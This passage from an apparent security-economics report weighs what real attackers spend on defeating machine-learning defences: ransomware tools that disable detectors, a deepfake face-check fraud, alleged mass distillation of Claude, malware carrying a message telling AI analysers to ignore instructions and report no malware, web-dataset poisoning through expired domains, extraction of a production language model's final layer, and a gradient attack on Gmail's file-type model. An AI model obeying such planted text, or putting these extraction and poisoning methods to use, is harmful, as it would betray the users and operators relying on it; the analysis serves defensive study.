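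Ransom payments suggest what a tool is worth to an intruder. ESET cites estimates by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that 28 per cent of victims paid in 2025 and that the median payment was nearly $60,000. If an intruder keeps 90 per cent of each ransom, a successful attack earns him about $15,000 on average. A $2,000 tool that he uses once then pays for itself if it raises his chance of success by about 13 percentage points. If he uses it ten times, 1.3 points are enough. The average payment is probably higher than the median because a few ransoms are very large, so an even smaller increase may be enough.

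Ransomware operators often write the software and rent it to affiliates, who break into companies. The operators take a monthly fee or a share of the ransom, typically 5 to 20 per cent. In March, ESET knew of only one such operation that had supplied affiliates with its own disabling tool, and that operation had closed. Affiliates normally found a tool themselves, by adapting published code or buying one.

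In June, ESET (2026) reported a current exception called Gentlemen, one of the five most active ransomware gangs in the first quarter of the year. Its operators maintain disabling tools for their affiliates, including at least eight variants of one they developed themselves, and often adopt newly published methods within days. Affiliates keep 90 per cent of each ransom. The tools are commoditised but have no separate price, because the operators pay the development cost once and recover it from their share of many ransoms.

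By the time of its half-year report, ESET was tracking over 100 tools, including more than 60 that exploit drivers. The number of different drivers exploited had risen from 35 to over 40. These figures count tools rather than attacks, and a company that studies the subject closely will find more tools. However, Poireault (2026), in *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques*, reports that another security company, Halcyon, also sees growing use. The two companies disagree about whether ransomware itself is increasing, which makes their agreement on this point slightly more convincing, although both sell protection against ransomware.

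Some ransomware gangs use trial and error. Warlock has tried dozens of tools for disabling security software in a single intrusion until one worked, and ESET suspects that AI generated part of one of these tools. Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* contrasts this with ordinary phishing and mass-market malware, which stop once security software blocks them. Ransomware intruders are at the keyboard and can react to each failure, so a defence that stops their first attempt may only delay them.

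The popularity of these tools is good evidence that attackers take the cheapest path. The attackers have money, some have considerable technical skill, and a detector is in their way. They could invest in deceiving it, but they mostly turn it off instead. Making the model inside the detector more robust would not help a company whose detector has been turned off.

The comparison is limited because disabling security software requires extensive control over the computer, which a phisher or spammer does not have over an email filter or a social media site. The disabling tool also has to avoid detection until it has disabled the software. ESET found that gangs disguise this tool and leave the encrypting program plain, and that the repacking service HeartCrypt protects one of the most common commercial disabling tools. The gangs therefore only have to hide one small program, which behaves less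 conspicuously than the encrypting program. If an attack on a malware classifier ever became worth buying, these tools would be an obvious place to use it.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Public collections of incidents contain few attacks on models. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of failures involving AI. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Two years earlier, the research company Gartner had predicted that 30 per cent of cyberattacks in 2022 would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples.

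The search is weak evidence against that forecast. The database collects failures of AI systems, not cyberattacks in general, so it cannot give a percentage. A keyword search also misses reports that don't use the keywords. A journalist who covers a phishing campaign will probably write about the stolen passwords, and may not know that the phishers blurred a logo to get past a classifier. The counts are too old to show how common such attacks are now. A higher count today could come from more attacks or just from more writing about AI, so a count is useful only if somebody reads the reports behind it.

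### Attacks that leave no alert

Every record described so far begins with something a detector flagged or a person noticed. An attack that fully succeeds may trigger no alert, which can distort comparisons between simple and sophisticated methods. Suppose criminals make 1,000 simple attempts, of which the detector flags 900, and 100 attempts using a sophisticated attack on the model, of which it flags 10. The sophisticated attempts are about 9 per cent of all attempts but only about 1 per cent of those the company sees.

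The phishing study has a form of this problem because it examined only pages the detector was uncertain about. Pages that the detector confidently called harmless never reached the analysts. An attacker who could see the score would keep altering his page until it was confidently called harmless, so the best attacks are the least likely to be in the sample. A phisher who can't see the score would find this harder, and some crude tricks also produce confident mistakes. The sample therefore probably undercounts every kind of successful evasion, though it isn't clear by how much for each.

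Victims' complaints could fill some of the gap. A company could take pages that customers had reported as phishing and look up how its detector had classified them at the time. The pages it had confidently passed would be the successful evasions that the 2022 study could not find. The company would still miss pages that nobody reported.

Phishing sites sometimes show the detector a different page from the one the victim sees. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own classifier. Some phishing kits, ready-made packages for building phishing sites, detect an automated browser and show it a blander page. Others start with a legitimate-looking page and reveal the fake form only after a click or a short delay. The log then contains a harmless screenshot and a verdict that is correct for that screenshot. The paper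 gives no figures on how often this happens. This method bypasses the model completely, so if it is common, the logs also understate how much attackers rely on simple tricks.

Ransomware data have a similar gap. ESET learns about tools that disable security software from its products and its incident investigations. A tool that disabled an ESET product before it could report anything would be harder to count, unless the victim asked for an investigation. Victims do notice encrypted files, so these attacks are less likely to go unnoticed than a successful phishing page.

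### Different attackers, identical traces

In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) study what a defender can infer about an attacker from the changes he made to his inputs. They describe an attacker by what he believes about the model, what changes he can make, and what outcome he wants. For linear models, they prove that if any two of these are fixed, some version of the third makes the observed attack the best possible choice, so the attack alone can't identify the attacker.

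A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A detector scores pages on two features, and the first counts twice as much as the second. One phisher knows this exactly and finds both features equally hard to change. If a₁ and a₂ are his changes to the features, he solves

maximise 2a₁ + a₂, subject to a₁² + a₂² ≤ 5,

and his best choice is a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. Another phisher knows nothing about the model and guesses that both features count equally, but he finds the second harder to change. He solves

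maximise a₁ + a₂, subject to a₁² + 2a₂² ≤ 6,

and also chooses a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. The first has perfect knowledge and follows the model's true gradient, while the second has guessed wrongly. An analyst who compares their pages will find exactly the same change.

Choi and colleagues also tried, in experiments, to infer an attacker's characteristics from its attacks. For linear models, their method could reproduce the attacker's behaviour almost perfectly. On two real datasets, it reproduced the attacks perfectly, but its estimates of the attacker's characteristics were further from the truth than its starting guess.

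Attacks on curved models reveal more, because the best change differs from one input to the next and each attack adds information. In tests on synthetic data, the researchers scored each estimate from 0 (no better than the starting guess) to 1 (as good as knowing the truth). Scores for the attacker's abilities and aims were close to 1, but scores for his knowledge of the model were much lower, between 0.02 and 0.34 with two features and between 0.64 and 0.72 with 16. An analyst trying to tell a gradient-based attack from a lucky guess would most want to establish what the attacker knew about the model.

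Real logs are harder to interpret than the data in these experiments. The method assumes that the defender has both the original input and the altered one, and knows the general form of the attacker's calculation. A phisher who builds a page from scratch leaves no original. The paper also includes no test of whether anyone could distinguish gradient-based pages from handmade ones, so it shows only that the problem is difficult in principle.

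A defender may be able to block the next attack by predicting what the attacker will do, without knowing his reasons or costs. When the researchers trained models against the attackers they had inferred, the models gained about 90 to 100 per cent of the robustness they would have gained from training against the true attacker. Testing the cheapest-path claim, however, requires knowing the attacker's reasons and costs.

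The driver a ransomware gang exploits is also often a misleading clue to its identity. ESET found the same vulnerable driver in unrelated tools for disabling security software, and found single tools that switched from one driver to another. There is also no reliable way to tell whether AI or a person wrote a piece of code, especially if the criminal has disguised it afterwards.

Criminals' internal records can show what a gang considered, paid for and gave up on, which cannot be learned from its attacks alone. ESET suspected in February 2026 that the operators of Gentlemen were developing tools for their affiliates to disable detectors, and a leak of the gang's internal data in May confirmed it. The leak included private chats and the addresses of bitcoin wallets that the gang allegedly used to buy equipment. ESET's account of the leak describes a great deal of work on disabling detectors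 and none on attacking the models inside them, but its researchers were looking for disabling tools.

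## Cases where attackers paid to attack the model itself

The cheapest-path claim is hardest to defend in cases where a criminal or a rival company put work into defeating a model. The best-known examples are a tax fraud in China that got past face recognition, the mass copying of commercial language models, and malware containing a message for AI analysis tools.

### The face check on a tax platform

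From 2018, a group of fraudsters in Shanghai issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. To do this, they had to pass a face check on a government platform. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that they bought high-definition photographs and personal details on the black market, then used an app to turn each photograph into a video of a face that nodded, blinked and opened its mouth. A modified phone sent the platform this video instead of its camera feed.

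PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* reproduces the steps listed for this fraud in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE. The steps include buying low-end phones, a customised version of Android and a virtual-camera app, but not computing gradients or training a surrogate model. The video showed the face of the person whose identity the fraudsters had stolen, so the face-comparison software probably made no mistake. The fraudsters beat the liveness check, which is supposed to establish that a living person is in front of the camera.

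None of these accounts gives the group's expenses, but market prices suggest that they were small. Caixin Global's *Investigation Reveals Your Face Worth Just 7 Cents to Scammers in China* (2020) reports that software for animating photographs cost 35 yuan, or $5. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, a seller offered a reporter a phone that performs the camera trick for 1,650 yuan, about $250. Together, the software and phone would have cost less than $260. Weiss (2021), in *Fraudsters Use Deepfake Biometrics to Hack China's Taxation System*, writes that the fraudsters used the 1,650-yuan phone, but Huanqiu gives that price only as the seller's offer.

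The usual figure for the group's gain is probably far too high. The South China Morning Post puts the value of the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) turned this into "losses of over $77 million", and the vulnerability database AVID (2023) reports that the two culprits collected $77 million. But forgers earn only the fees paid by buyers, who use the fake invoices to reduce their taxes. If the fees were 3 per cent of the invoices' value, an invented figure, the group took in about $2.3 million.

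The people who defeated the face check may have earned much less than that. They had also defeated face checks on government, security, payment and consumer apps for other customers, according to *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper's report of a prosecutors' briefing. Huanqiu reports that the suspects said they charged 25 to 300 yuan a job. The kit would pay for itself after about 70 jobs at the lowest fee or six at the highest.

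Attackers could get past some apps even more cheaply. *Living a Lie* (2024), a study of liveness checks, scanned 18,096 apps and found 802 that used a known face-recognition library. It reports that more than half of the libraries had weak security, and that criminals could exploit the flaws to forge an identity without a deepfake. It is unclear whether the tax platform had such a flaw in 2018. The fraudsters could also have paid people to register in their own names, but no price for that is available.

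Huanqiu describes a more sophisticated method that also worked. Researchers from a company with roots at Tsinghua University used an adversarial-example attack to design a pair of glasses from a single photograph of the victim. A person wearing such glasses unlocked 19 models of smartphone in 15 minutes and got past the face checks of more than ten financial and government apps. The criminals used cheap animation software against similar apps, as the cheapest-path claim would predict. However, they began in 2018, before the researchers announced their result, so their choice is not evidence that they compared the two methods.

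Criminals can now buy a ready-made tool for the cheaper method. PromptRiskDB also has an October 2024 entry on ProKYC, which produces fake identity documents and matching selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial services. ProKYC's customers don't need to understand face recognition, just as HeartCrypt's customers don't need to understand antivirus software.

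### Copying a language model through fake accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is a form of model extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of extracting its language model, Claude, this way. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

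Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those from unrelated customers to make the copying harder to notice. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another. The companies used their prompts to copy what Claude did best, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers against criteria, which produces data for training a model to reason.

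Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. But its post only summarises this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies and argues in the same post for limits on chip exports to China. Just Security, an online publication on law and policy, reports that three leading American developers disclosed such copying in February 2026. One of them, OpenAI, told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. This makes it more credible that such copying happens, though OpenAI is also a competitor.

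The accounts were probably a minor expense compared with the answers. The average fee for verifying a US account in the Cambridge index is $0.26. At that price, 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200, although the average may not apply to Claude. If each exchange cost 5 cents on average, an illustrative figure, MiniMax would have paid $650,000, Moonshot $170,000 and DeepSeek $7,500. Hiring specialists at $50 an hour to write MiniMax's 13 million answers instead would have cost $65 million, assuming six minutes per answer.

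The companies could have learned more cheaply from models that anyone can download, without resellers or fake accounts, but they presumably thought these models were not good enough. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax cared a great deal about the quality of the answers. Anthropic does not report how much the companies' own models improved, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the return.

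To train a copy, the copier needs only text from the target model, because the gradients used in training are those of the copier's own model. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for suspicious patterns in its traffic, and the resellers tried to evade them by spreading requests over many accounts. Spammers use the same kind of evasion, which requires no knowledge of how the classifiers work.

### Malware with a message for AI tools

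In 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample that contained a message telling AI analysis tools to ignore their earlier instructions and report that they had found no malware. The message failed against the language models Check Point tested it on, and the malware appeared to be an unfinished prototype.

This is an attack on the model, but it costs almost nothing. Suppose the author spent ten minutes on the message, worth about $8 at $50 an hour, and gains $20 from each file that gets through. If the message saved one file in 1,000 from detection, it would pay for itself after about 420 files. But Berlin's objection to published attacks applies even more strongly here, because an ordinary scanner can search for a fixed sentence.

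| Case | Goal | What the attackers spent | What they gained | Cheaper route | Gradients of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face check on the tax platform | Verified identities for issuing fake invoices | Perhaps $260 for a kit, plus labour | Fees of 25 to 300 yuan a job; the fraud's total income is unknown | Security flaws in some apps, perhaps not in this one | No |
| Copying of Claude, according to Anthropic | A better model of their own | About 24,000 accounts and the price of over 16 million exchanges | Training data; the improvement is unknown | Freely available models, probably weaker | No |
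| Malware with a message for AI tools | A verdict of "harmless" | Probably minutes of work | Nothing in Check Point's tests | None known; repacking costs about $20 a file | No |

### Demonstrations by researchers

Lists of real-world attacks on AI include many that no criminal carried out. Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed eight prominent examples, most of them from ATLAS, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They counted an attack as real if it took place outside research, against the organisation's wishes and with intent to harm. For each example, they also asked whether the attacker had an easier alternative, whether success would have achieved the attacker's goal, and whether ordinary security measures would have stopped the attack.

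The tax fraud is the only one of the eight cases in which criminals defeated a model for money. In another, Google accused Microsoft in 2011 of copying its search results for Bing. Microsoft denied copying them in the way Google described, and neither side needed machine learning. Researchers produced three more cases by copying a translation model, designing a hat that defeats face recognition and playing a sound that deceives a voice check. In the other three, someone found a weakness in a commercial system and reported it.

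Two of these reported weaknesses are the best-known examples of defeating a commercial security product through its model. In 2019, researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus product, which combined a machine-learning detector with a list of trusted programs meant to prevent false alarms. They extracted text associated with the trusted programs and added it to malicious files, which the product then judged harmless. By 2005, spammers' tricks had already inspired research on the same idea, called the "good word" attack. Studying the product was the costly step. Once someone had found the right text, adding it to another file cost almost nothing, so a repacking service could easily have sold the method.

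The attack on Proofpoint, a company that filters email, used methods much closer to those in research papers. Proofpoint's system wrote information about its verdicts into the emails it processed. Researchers used this information to train a surrogate model, then found changes to emails that worked on both the surrogate and the real scorer. Raff and colleagues think a spammer would have gained little from this attack, because other parts of the filter still worked.

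In both cases a criminal had the means and a motive, and the company fixed the problem after hearing about it. Raff and colleagues note that such attacks may never have been confirmed in criminal use. Criminals may have had no interest in the weakness, never heard of it, or used it without anyone noticing. ATLAS still accepts demonstrations, so its number of entries doesn't show how often criminals attack models. For example, according to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, it added a scenario that iProov, which sells face verification, had developed with its own testers.

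Raff and colleagues reviewed attacks that use machine learning, so they reasonably left out attacks that people carried out by hand, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. But this excludes many of the cheapest attacks on models, so the review can't be used to estimate what share of real attackers choose a cheap method.

### What the real cases have in common

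The attackers in these cases could spread their costs over many uses, which explains some attacks that a large reward does not. Somebody who defeats a face check for 25 yuan earns little from each customer, but he can afford to do it because he has already paid for the kit and can reuse it. The copying companies were competing in a valuable market, but they also spread their costs, since a better model serves all their customers and a reseller's accounts serve many buyers. The message in the malware could be added to every later file for free.

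Attackers also have more reason to pay for an attack on a model when they have no good substitute. A phisher who cannot get past an email filter can send a text message, but the tax fraudsters needed the platform's approval to issue invoices there. The copying companies wanted the model's own abilities. A weaker teacher model would probably have given them less, and paying people to write the answers would have cost far more.

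These attacks were also cheap. The fraudsters used photographs and consumer software, and the companies copying models asked questions and saved the answers. There is no sign in any of the three cases that the attackers computed the target's gradients. The cases contradict the idea that real attackers leave models alone, but they support the narrower premise that attackers avoid mathematical methods. However, there are only three cases, and they became public because somebody noticed them.

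### Whether any case could refute the claim

Attacker costs can easily explain each of these cases after the event, but they do not predict what a company will do, because the explanation can be adjusted to fit either outcome. If a company copies a rival's model, an analyst can say that copying was cheaper than building, and if it builds its own, that fake accounts carried too much legal risk.

Model copying comes closest to a real test of cost arguments, because Raff and colleagues had already applied one to it. In 2025 they called model theft "problematically unrealistic". They argued that a thief might as well build his own model, since a copy can never be better than the original and will always lag behind. They also dismissed the copying of a translation service, because researchers had copied only one language pair and a thief would have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times to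 get the whole product. If Anthropic's accusation the next year is true, three companies found copying worthwhile, and one of them made 13 million requests.

Their prediction was more cautious than that phrase suggests. They were writing about an average company, and elsewhere they rated theft through queries as possible but unlikely. Still, their argument failed for two reasons. They assumed that a thief wants to replace the whole product, but the companies that did the copying already had their own models and wanted to improve particular abilities. They also treated a copy that lags behind the original as worthless, but a company that is even further behind gains from it.

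Raff and colleagues had a sound rule, that copying a model must take clearly less effort than building one. They can fairly keep it and say they misjudged the effort, but their claim is then only as reliable as their cost estimates. They based their probabilities for the different types of attack on their own judgement, not on prices.

Their test for realism can't settle the matter either. One of their objections to a supposed attack is that the attacker would have to pass up an easier way to reach the same goal. That is a reasonable objection to a hypothetical attack, but it can't be used to show that real attackers never pass up an easier way, because discarding every case in which they did assumes the conclusion. They also predict that attacks on models will eventually become the easiest route against a company that improves only its ordinary security, but they give no date or measure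 of ease, so no observation could prove the prediction wrong.

To test the claim, an analyst has to write down the available routes and their costs before attackers choose, because afterwards it would be tempting to call whatever they chose the cheapest. Anthropic's post describes an opportunity to do this. The company has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which resellers had exploited most often. If the claim is right, resellers will move to the next cheapest kind of account, or to another company's model if that offers better value.

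A similar test would work for face checks. Suppose a platform learns to block virtual cameras, and an analyst estimates the prices of the remaining options (the figures here are invented). A criminal can pay a willing person 200 yuan to register for each job, buy a phone with altered hardware for 3,000 yuan, or spend 20,000 yuan developing adversarial glasses and another 100 yuan on each pair. All three work equally often. If the claim is right, criminals with fewer than 15 jobs will pay people and those with more will buy the phone. The glasses cost more than the phone at any scale, so the claim is wrong if many criminals choose them despite knowing about the phone and being able to get one.

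This works even with rough estimates. The glasses would still be the worse choice even if the phone cost three times as much. The choice between the phone and the paid helpers depends more on the exact price, because a criminal with 20 jobs would prefer the phone at 3,000 yuan but the helpers if the phone cost 5,000. An analyst who isn't sure of the price should not count either choice as evidence.

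## Experiments that price attacks on models

Researchers who attack models sometimes publish what an attack took to prepare, which criminals seldom do, and several have given a price in dollars. Most of these prices cover what the attacker has to buy, such as queries or web addresses, but not the attacker's labour. A 2021 contest shows how much difference that labour can make, because its organisers recorded dates as well as queries.

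### A phishing contest

The organisers gave each team ten phishing pages and access to seven detectors, which scored a page from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be phishing. A team could change a page's HTML as long as the page still looked the same. It earned a point for each detector whose score it brought below 0.1, and query counts broke ties. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed the records of the four teams that got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

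The prices in this table use invented rates of $0.01 a query and $100 a person-day. The labour figure is an upper limit because it includes every day from the start of the contest to the team's last submission.

| Place | Queries | Cost of queries | People | Last submission | Ceiling on labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | $3.20 | 2 | Day 42 | $8,400 |
| Second | 343 | $3.43 | Unknown | Day 41 | Unknown |
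| Third | 608 | $6.08 | 1 | Day 12 | $1,200 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | $99.82 | Unknown | Day 42 | Unknown |

The winners' attack used 47 per cent fewer queries than the third-placed contestant's but may have taken seven times as much labour. (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight times, but two people for 42 days is 84 person-days, seven times the third-placed contestant's 12.) The winners' extra $7,200 of labour saved 288 queries, so it would pay off only if each query cost more than $25.

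These are calendar days, and nobody recorded how many hours the teams worked. The winners made their first submission on day 31 and the third-placed contestant made his on day 5. If we count only from those dates, the labour comes to 24 person-days for the winners and 8 for the third-placed contestant, and the winners' method pays off once a query costs about $5.60. That is still about 500 times the 1.1 cents estimated earlier for a flagged query on a throwaway Facebook account. If the two winners worked less than four full days each, their attack may have been the cheaper one.

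The rules encouraged the winners to use fewer queries, even if the attack took longer. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, said they first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries. They changed their minds when they saw that the leader had needed only 343, and altered the HTML by hand, using their knowledge of how web pages work. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt the timing in this account because the score of 343 appeared ten days after the winners' first submission.

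A criminal who can test his pages cheaply has the opposite incentive. The fourth team probably automated its attack. It made 9,374 more queries than the third-placed contestant, which at $0.01 each cost $94, less than one day of labour. If the team needed three days to write its software, the whole attack cost about $400, a third of the upper estimate for the third-placed contestant's attack.

The teams also learned from each other. From day 12, the public leaderboard showed that someone had achieved a perfect score with 608 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues think the second-placed team would probably not have got down to 343 queries without knowing this. Once one attacker has shown that an attack is possible, later attackers don't have to spend effort finding that out.

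### Malware hidden inside other programs

The previous year's contest had two phases. In the first, defenders submitted malware detectors, which had to catch at least 90 per cent of malicious files and wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of harmless ones. In the second, attackers received 50 malicious Windows programs and tried to get them past the detectors while keeping the programs working.

The best defence combined a search for known patterns, a machine-learning model and a layer designed to counter attackers who keep sending variants. It stopped 77 per cent of the files attackers submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their programs past every detector, including this one, by embedding each program in another. They wrote that complex methods existed but known, simple techniques were enough.

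The 77 per cent is an average over all the attackers, so a defender could take little reassurance from it once the winners' method went on sale. The contest did not establish a price for that method. HeartCrypt, the repacking service described earlier, sells a similar kind of disguise for $20 a file, or $1,000 for 50 files, but nobody tested its files against the contest's detectors.

More sophisticated methods can have costs that are not included in a price per query. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) describes one in which a program learns by trial and error which changes to make to a piece of malware. The method needs thousands of queries, and because a change may break the malware, the attacker has to run each new version in an isolated environment to check that it still works. If each check takes one minute, checking 5,000 versions takes about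 83 hours of computing, even if the queries are free.

Such costs can fall quickly, though. Demetrio and colleagues used a free software library that includes most of the known attacks on malware detectors and lets users run them from the command line. Someone who downloads it saves most of the development cost but still has to test whether the attacks work on the target product.

### Buying part of a training dataset

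Many poisoning experiments assume the attacker can already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker would change it and what that would cost.

The largest image datasets are often lists of web addresses for captioned images. People training a model download the images from those addresses, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then, some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy one and put any image at the listed address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will receive it.

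The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either of two such datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of 400 million images, or 0.15 cents an image. If a domain costs $12 a year, $60 buys five, and each would have to host about 8,000 images. This is plausible because the attacker can start with the domains that offer the most images per dollar, though later purchases would then buy fewer images for the same money. With $1,000, the attacker could have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of each of the ten datasets in the study. Older datasets were generally cheaper to poison because more of their domains had expired.

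The $60 leaves out the labour of finding the domains. The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in the ten datasets, once in May and once in August 2022, and then checked which were for sale. If this took a programmer a week at $50 an hour, it would cost $2,000, over 30 times as much as the domains. But the programmer would need to do most of this work only once to poison several datasets.

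The price also applies only if the attacker can use any images. In earlier experiments, poisoning 0.01 per cent of the training data was enough for some kinds of attack, but the attacker could also write the captions. An attacker who buys a domain has to accept the captions already in the list. If he wants a model to misread one company's logo, he needs domains whose captions suit that purpose, and these may be expensive or not for sale.

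This attack is simple and uses no gradients or queries. Carlini and colleagues also describe a method that requires no purchase. Volunteers remove most vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but the site copies its articles for public download in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets his text into the download, where it stays after volunteers correct the article. Carlini and colleagues did not compare either method with the simpler option of evading the finished model.

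Criminals already buy expired domains for purposes such as showing advertisements, spreading malware or taking over email accounts, so poisoning has to pay better than these uses. The researchers knew of no real case of anyone poisoning this kind of dataset.

Six of the ten datasets have since added a digital fingerprint for each image, so that the downloading software can reject an image that has changed. The researchers also added this check to the most popular downloading program and warned Wikipedia about the timing of its copies. An attacker gets nothing for his $60 from a user who checks the fingerprints. However, the user also loses some harmless images, because the check rejects any that a website has resized or cropped.

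### Extracting part of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted part of several commercial language models through OpenAI's paid API. They spent less than $20 to recover the whole final layer of two small models, ada and babbage.

A language model first turns a prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p). The final layer, a table of numbers W, converts this list into a score for each of the l words or parts of words that the model could produce next:

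scores = W · g(p).

The width h is usually a few thousand, while l may be 100,000. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of only h basic lists. For example, suppose a model has three possible words and a width of two. If two prompts give the scores (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), a third might give (2, 3, 5), which is twice the first plus three times the second. The attacker will never find more than two independent lists, however many prompts he tries, so he knows the width is two.

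With a real model, the attacker sends slightly more than h random prompts and uses a standard calculation to count the independent lists. The same calculation recovers W, except for an unknown h × h transformation. The researchers tested this on six models whose width was public. For five of them, the count was within one of the published width. For the sixth, it was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model actually used only 757 dimensions.

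OpenAI's service returned scores for only the most likely words, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 words of their choice. The attacker could raise the scores of other words to bring them into the list, then work out their original scores. The price of the attack comes from the many queries this takes.

For a larger model, gpt-3.5-turbo, the team paid less than $200 to find the width and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000. The difference is reasonable because recovering the full layer requires the scores of every word, while finding the width requires the scores of only slightly more than h words. For a model with 100,000 words and a width of 5,000, the full layer requires about 20 times as many scores.

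The labour probably cost far more than the queries. If each of the 14 authors worked on the attack for two weeks at $50 an hour, their labour cost $56,000. A later attacker could have read the paper and paid little more than the query price, but after the team warned OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The team had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards.

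The attack probably would not have benefited anyone much. Nobody can run a language model with only its last layer. The width gives a competitor a clue to the model's size, but comparing the model's published test results with those of models of known size gives a rougher estimate for free. A competitor who wants the model's abilities would do better to train their own model on its answers, as Anthropic says three companies did with Claude.

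Copying a whole model's behaviour can also be cheap if the model does a narrow job. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports copying two commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search for texts with similar meanings. The training data cost about $88 in fees for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's, and the whole attack cost less than $300. That total could cover other expenses such as rented computers, but not much of the researchers' time.

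The copy has commercial value because its owner no longer has to pay embedding fees. But a customer who expects to spend less than $300 on embeddings has no reason to make a copy, and anybody can download a free embedding model instead. The copy itself started from BERT, a free language model. Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's, probably because it also started from a version of BERT.

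### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

The best argument for a gradient-based attack on a deployed detector comes from Google. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked the software that checks Gmail attachments for malware.

Running every scanner on every file would cost Gmail too much. It first checks for known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. A small neural network called Magika helps to identify the type. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs, and the attacker doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner.

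Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file. The attack computes the gradient to find which of these bytes most affect the result, tries new values for them, keeps the best change and repeats. It alters only bytes the file can work without, such as comments. It fooled Magika 90 per cent of the time on seven common file types by changing 13 bytes.

Nasr and colleagues argue that an attacker should prefer this method to others here, which contradicts the premise that attacks that use a model's mathematics usually cost more. Their main reason, which is convincing, is that Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so an attacker could download the exact model and compute its gradients on his own computer. He would not need to build a surrogate, or to query Gmail before the file was ready.

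They are less convincing on how hard the alternative is. They describe the usual way of disguising malware as laborious, but a criminal can pay $20 to have a Windows program repacked. That price may not apply to Gmail attachments, because Gmail refuses files ending in ".exe", but the comparison should include the price of buying a disguise as well as the effort of making one.

The study also does not put a price on the attack. It counts changed bytes, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker can change more of them if necessary. They also describe an attacker who searches without gradients, choosing changes at random and keeping the best. When the model is on the attacker's own computer, the two searches differ in cost only by the computing they use. Suppose the gradient search takes one minute on a computer that rents for $2 an hour, and the random search takes 100 times as long.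 Using gradients then saves $3.30 a file, which is trivial for one file but adds up to $33,000 for 10,000.

Labour would be a larger expense for most criminals, because they have to understand each file format well enough to know which bytes they can change. Several of the researchers had helped create Magika, so an outsider would probably have needed longer.

The full test on Gmail also relied on simple tricks. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and altered it to deceive both conventional file-type checks and Magika. They also removed the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail apparently sends files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file to a second account that the researchers controlled. The file opened normally on one version of Linux, but users of other systems might have to restore the ending themselves, and many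 would not bother, so a criminal who got past the scanner this way would lose some victims.

Google has since replaced the model in Gmail with a version that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before processing them. Retraining alone would not have been enough, because an attack that changed ten bytes and was prepared on one retrained copy fooled another 35 per cent of the time, and preparing it on several copies at once raised the success rate considerably. Against the new version, even an attacker who trained 512 surrogate models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. If each surrogate cost $10 to train, the attacker would spend $5,120 before sending the first email. An attacker who sends test files to Gmail itself may do better, but would need accounts to send them from.

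### False news for trading agents

An attack can also exploit what a model is supposed to do. Some investors now use trading agents built on language models to read the news and buy or sell shares for them. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) fed such agents false stories about 15 American companies and recorded how often an agent's decision changed.

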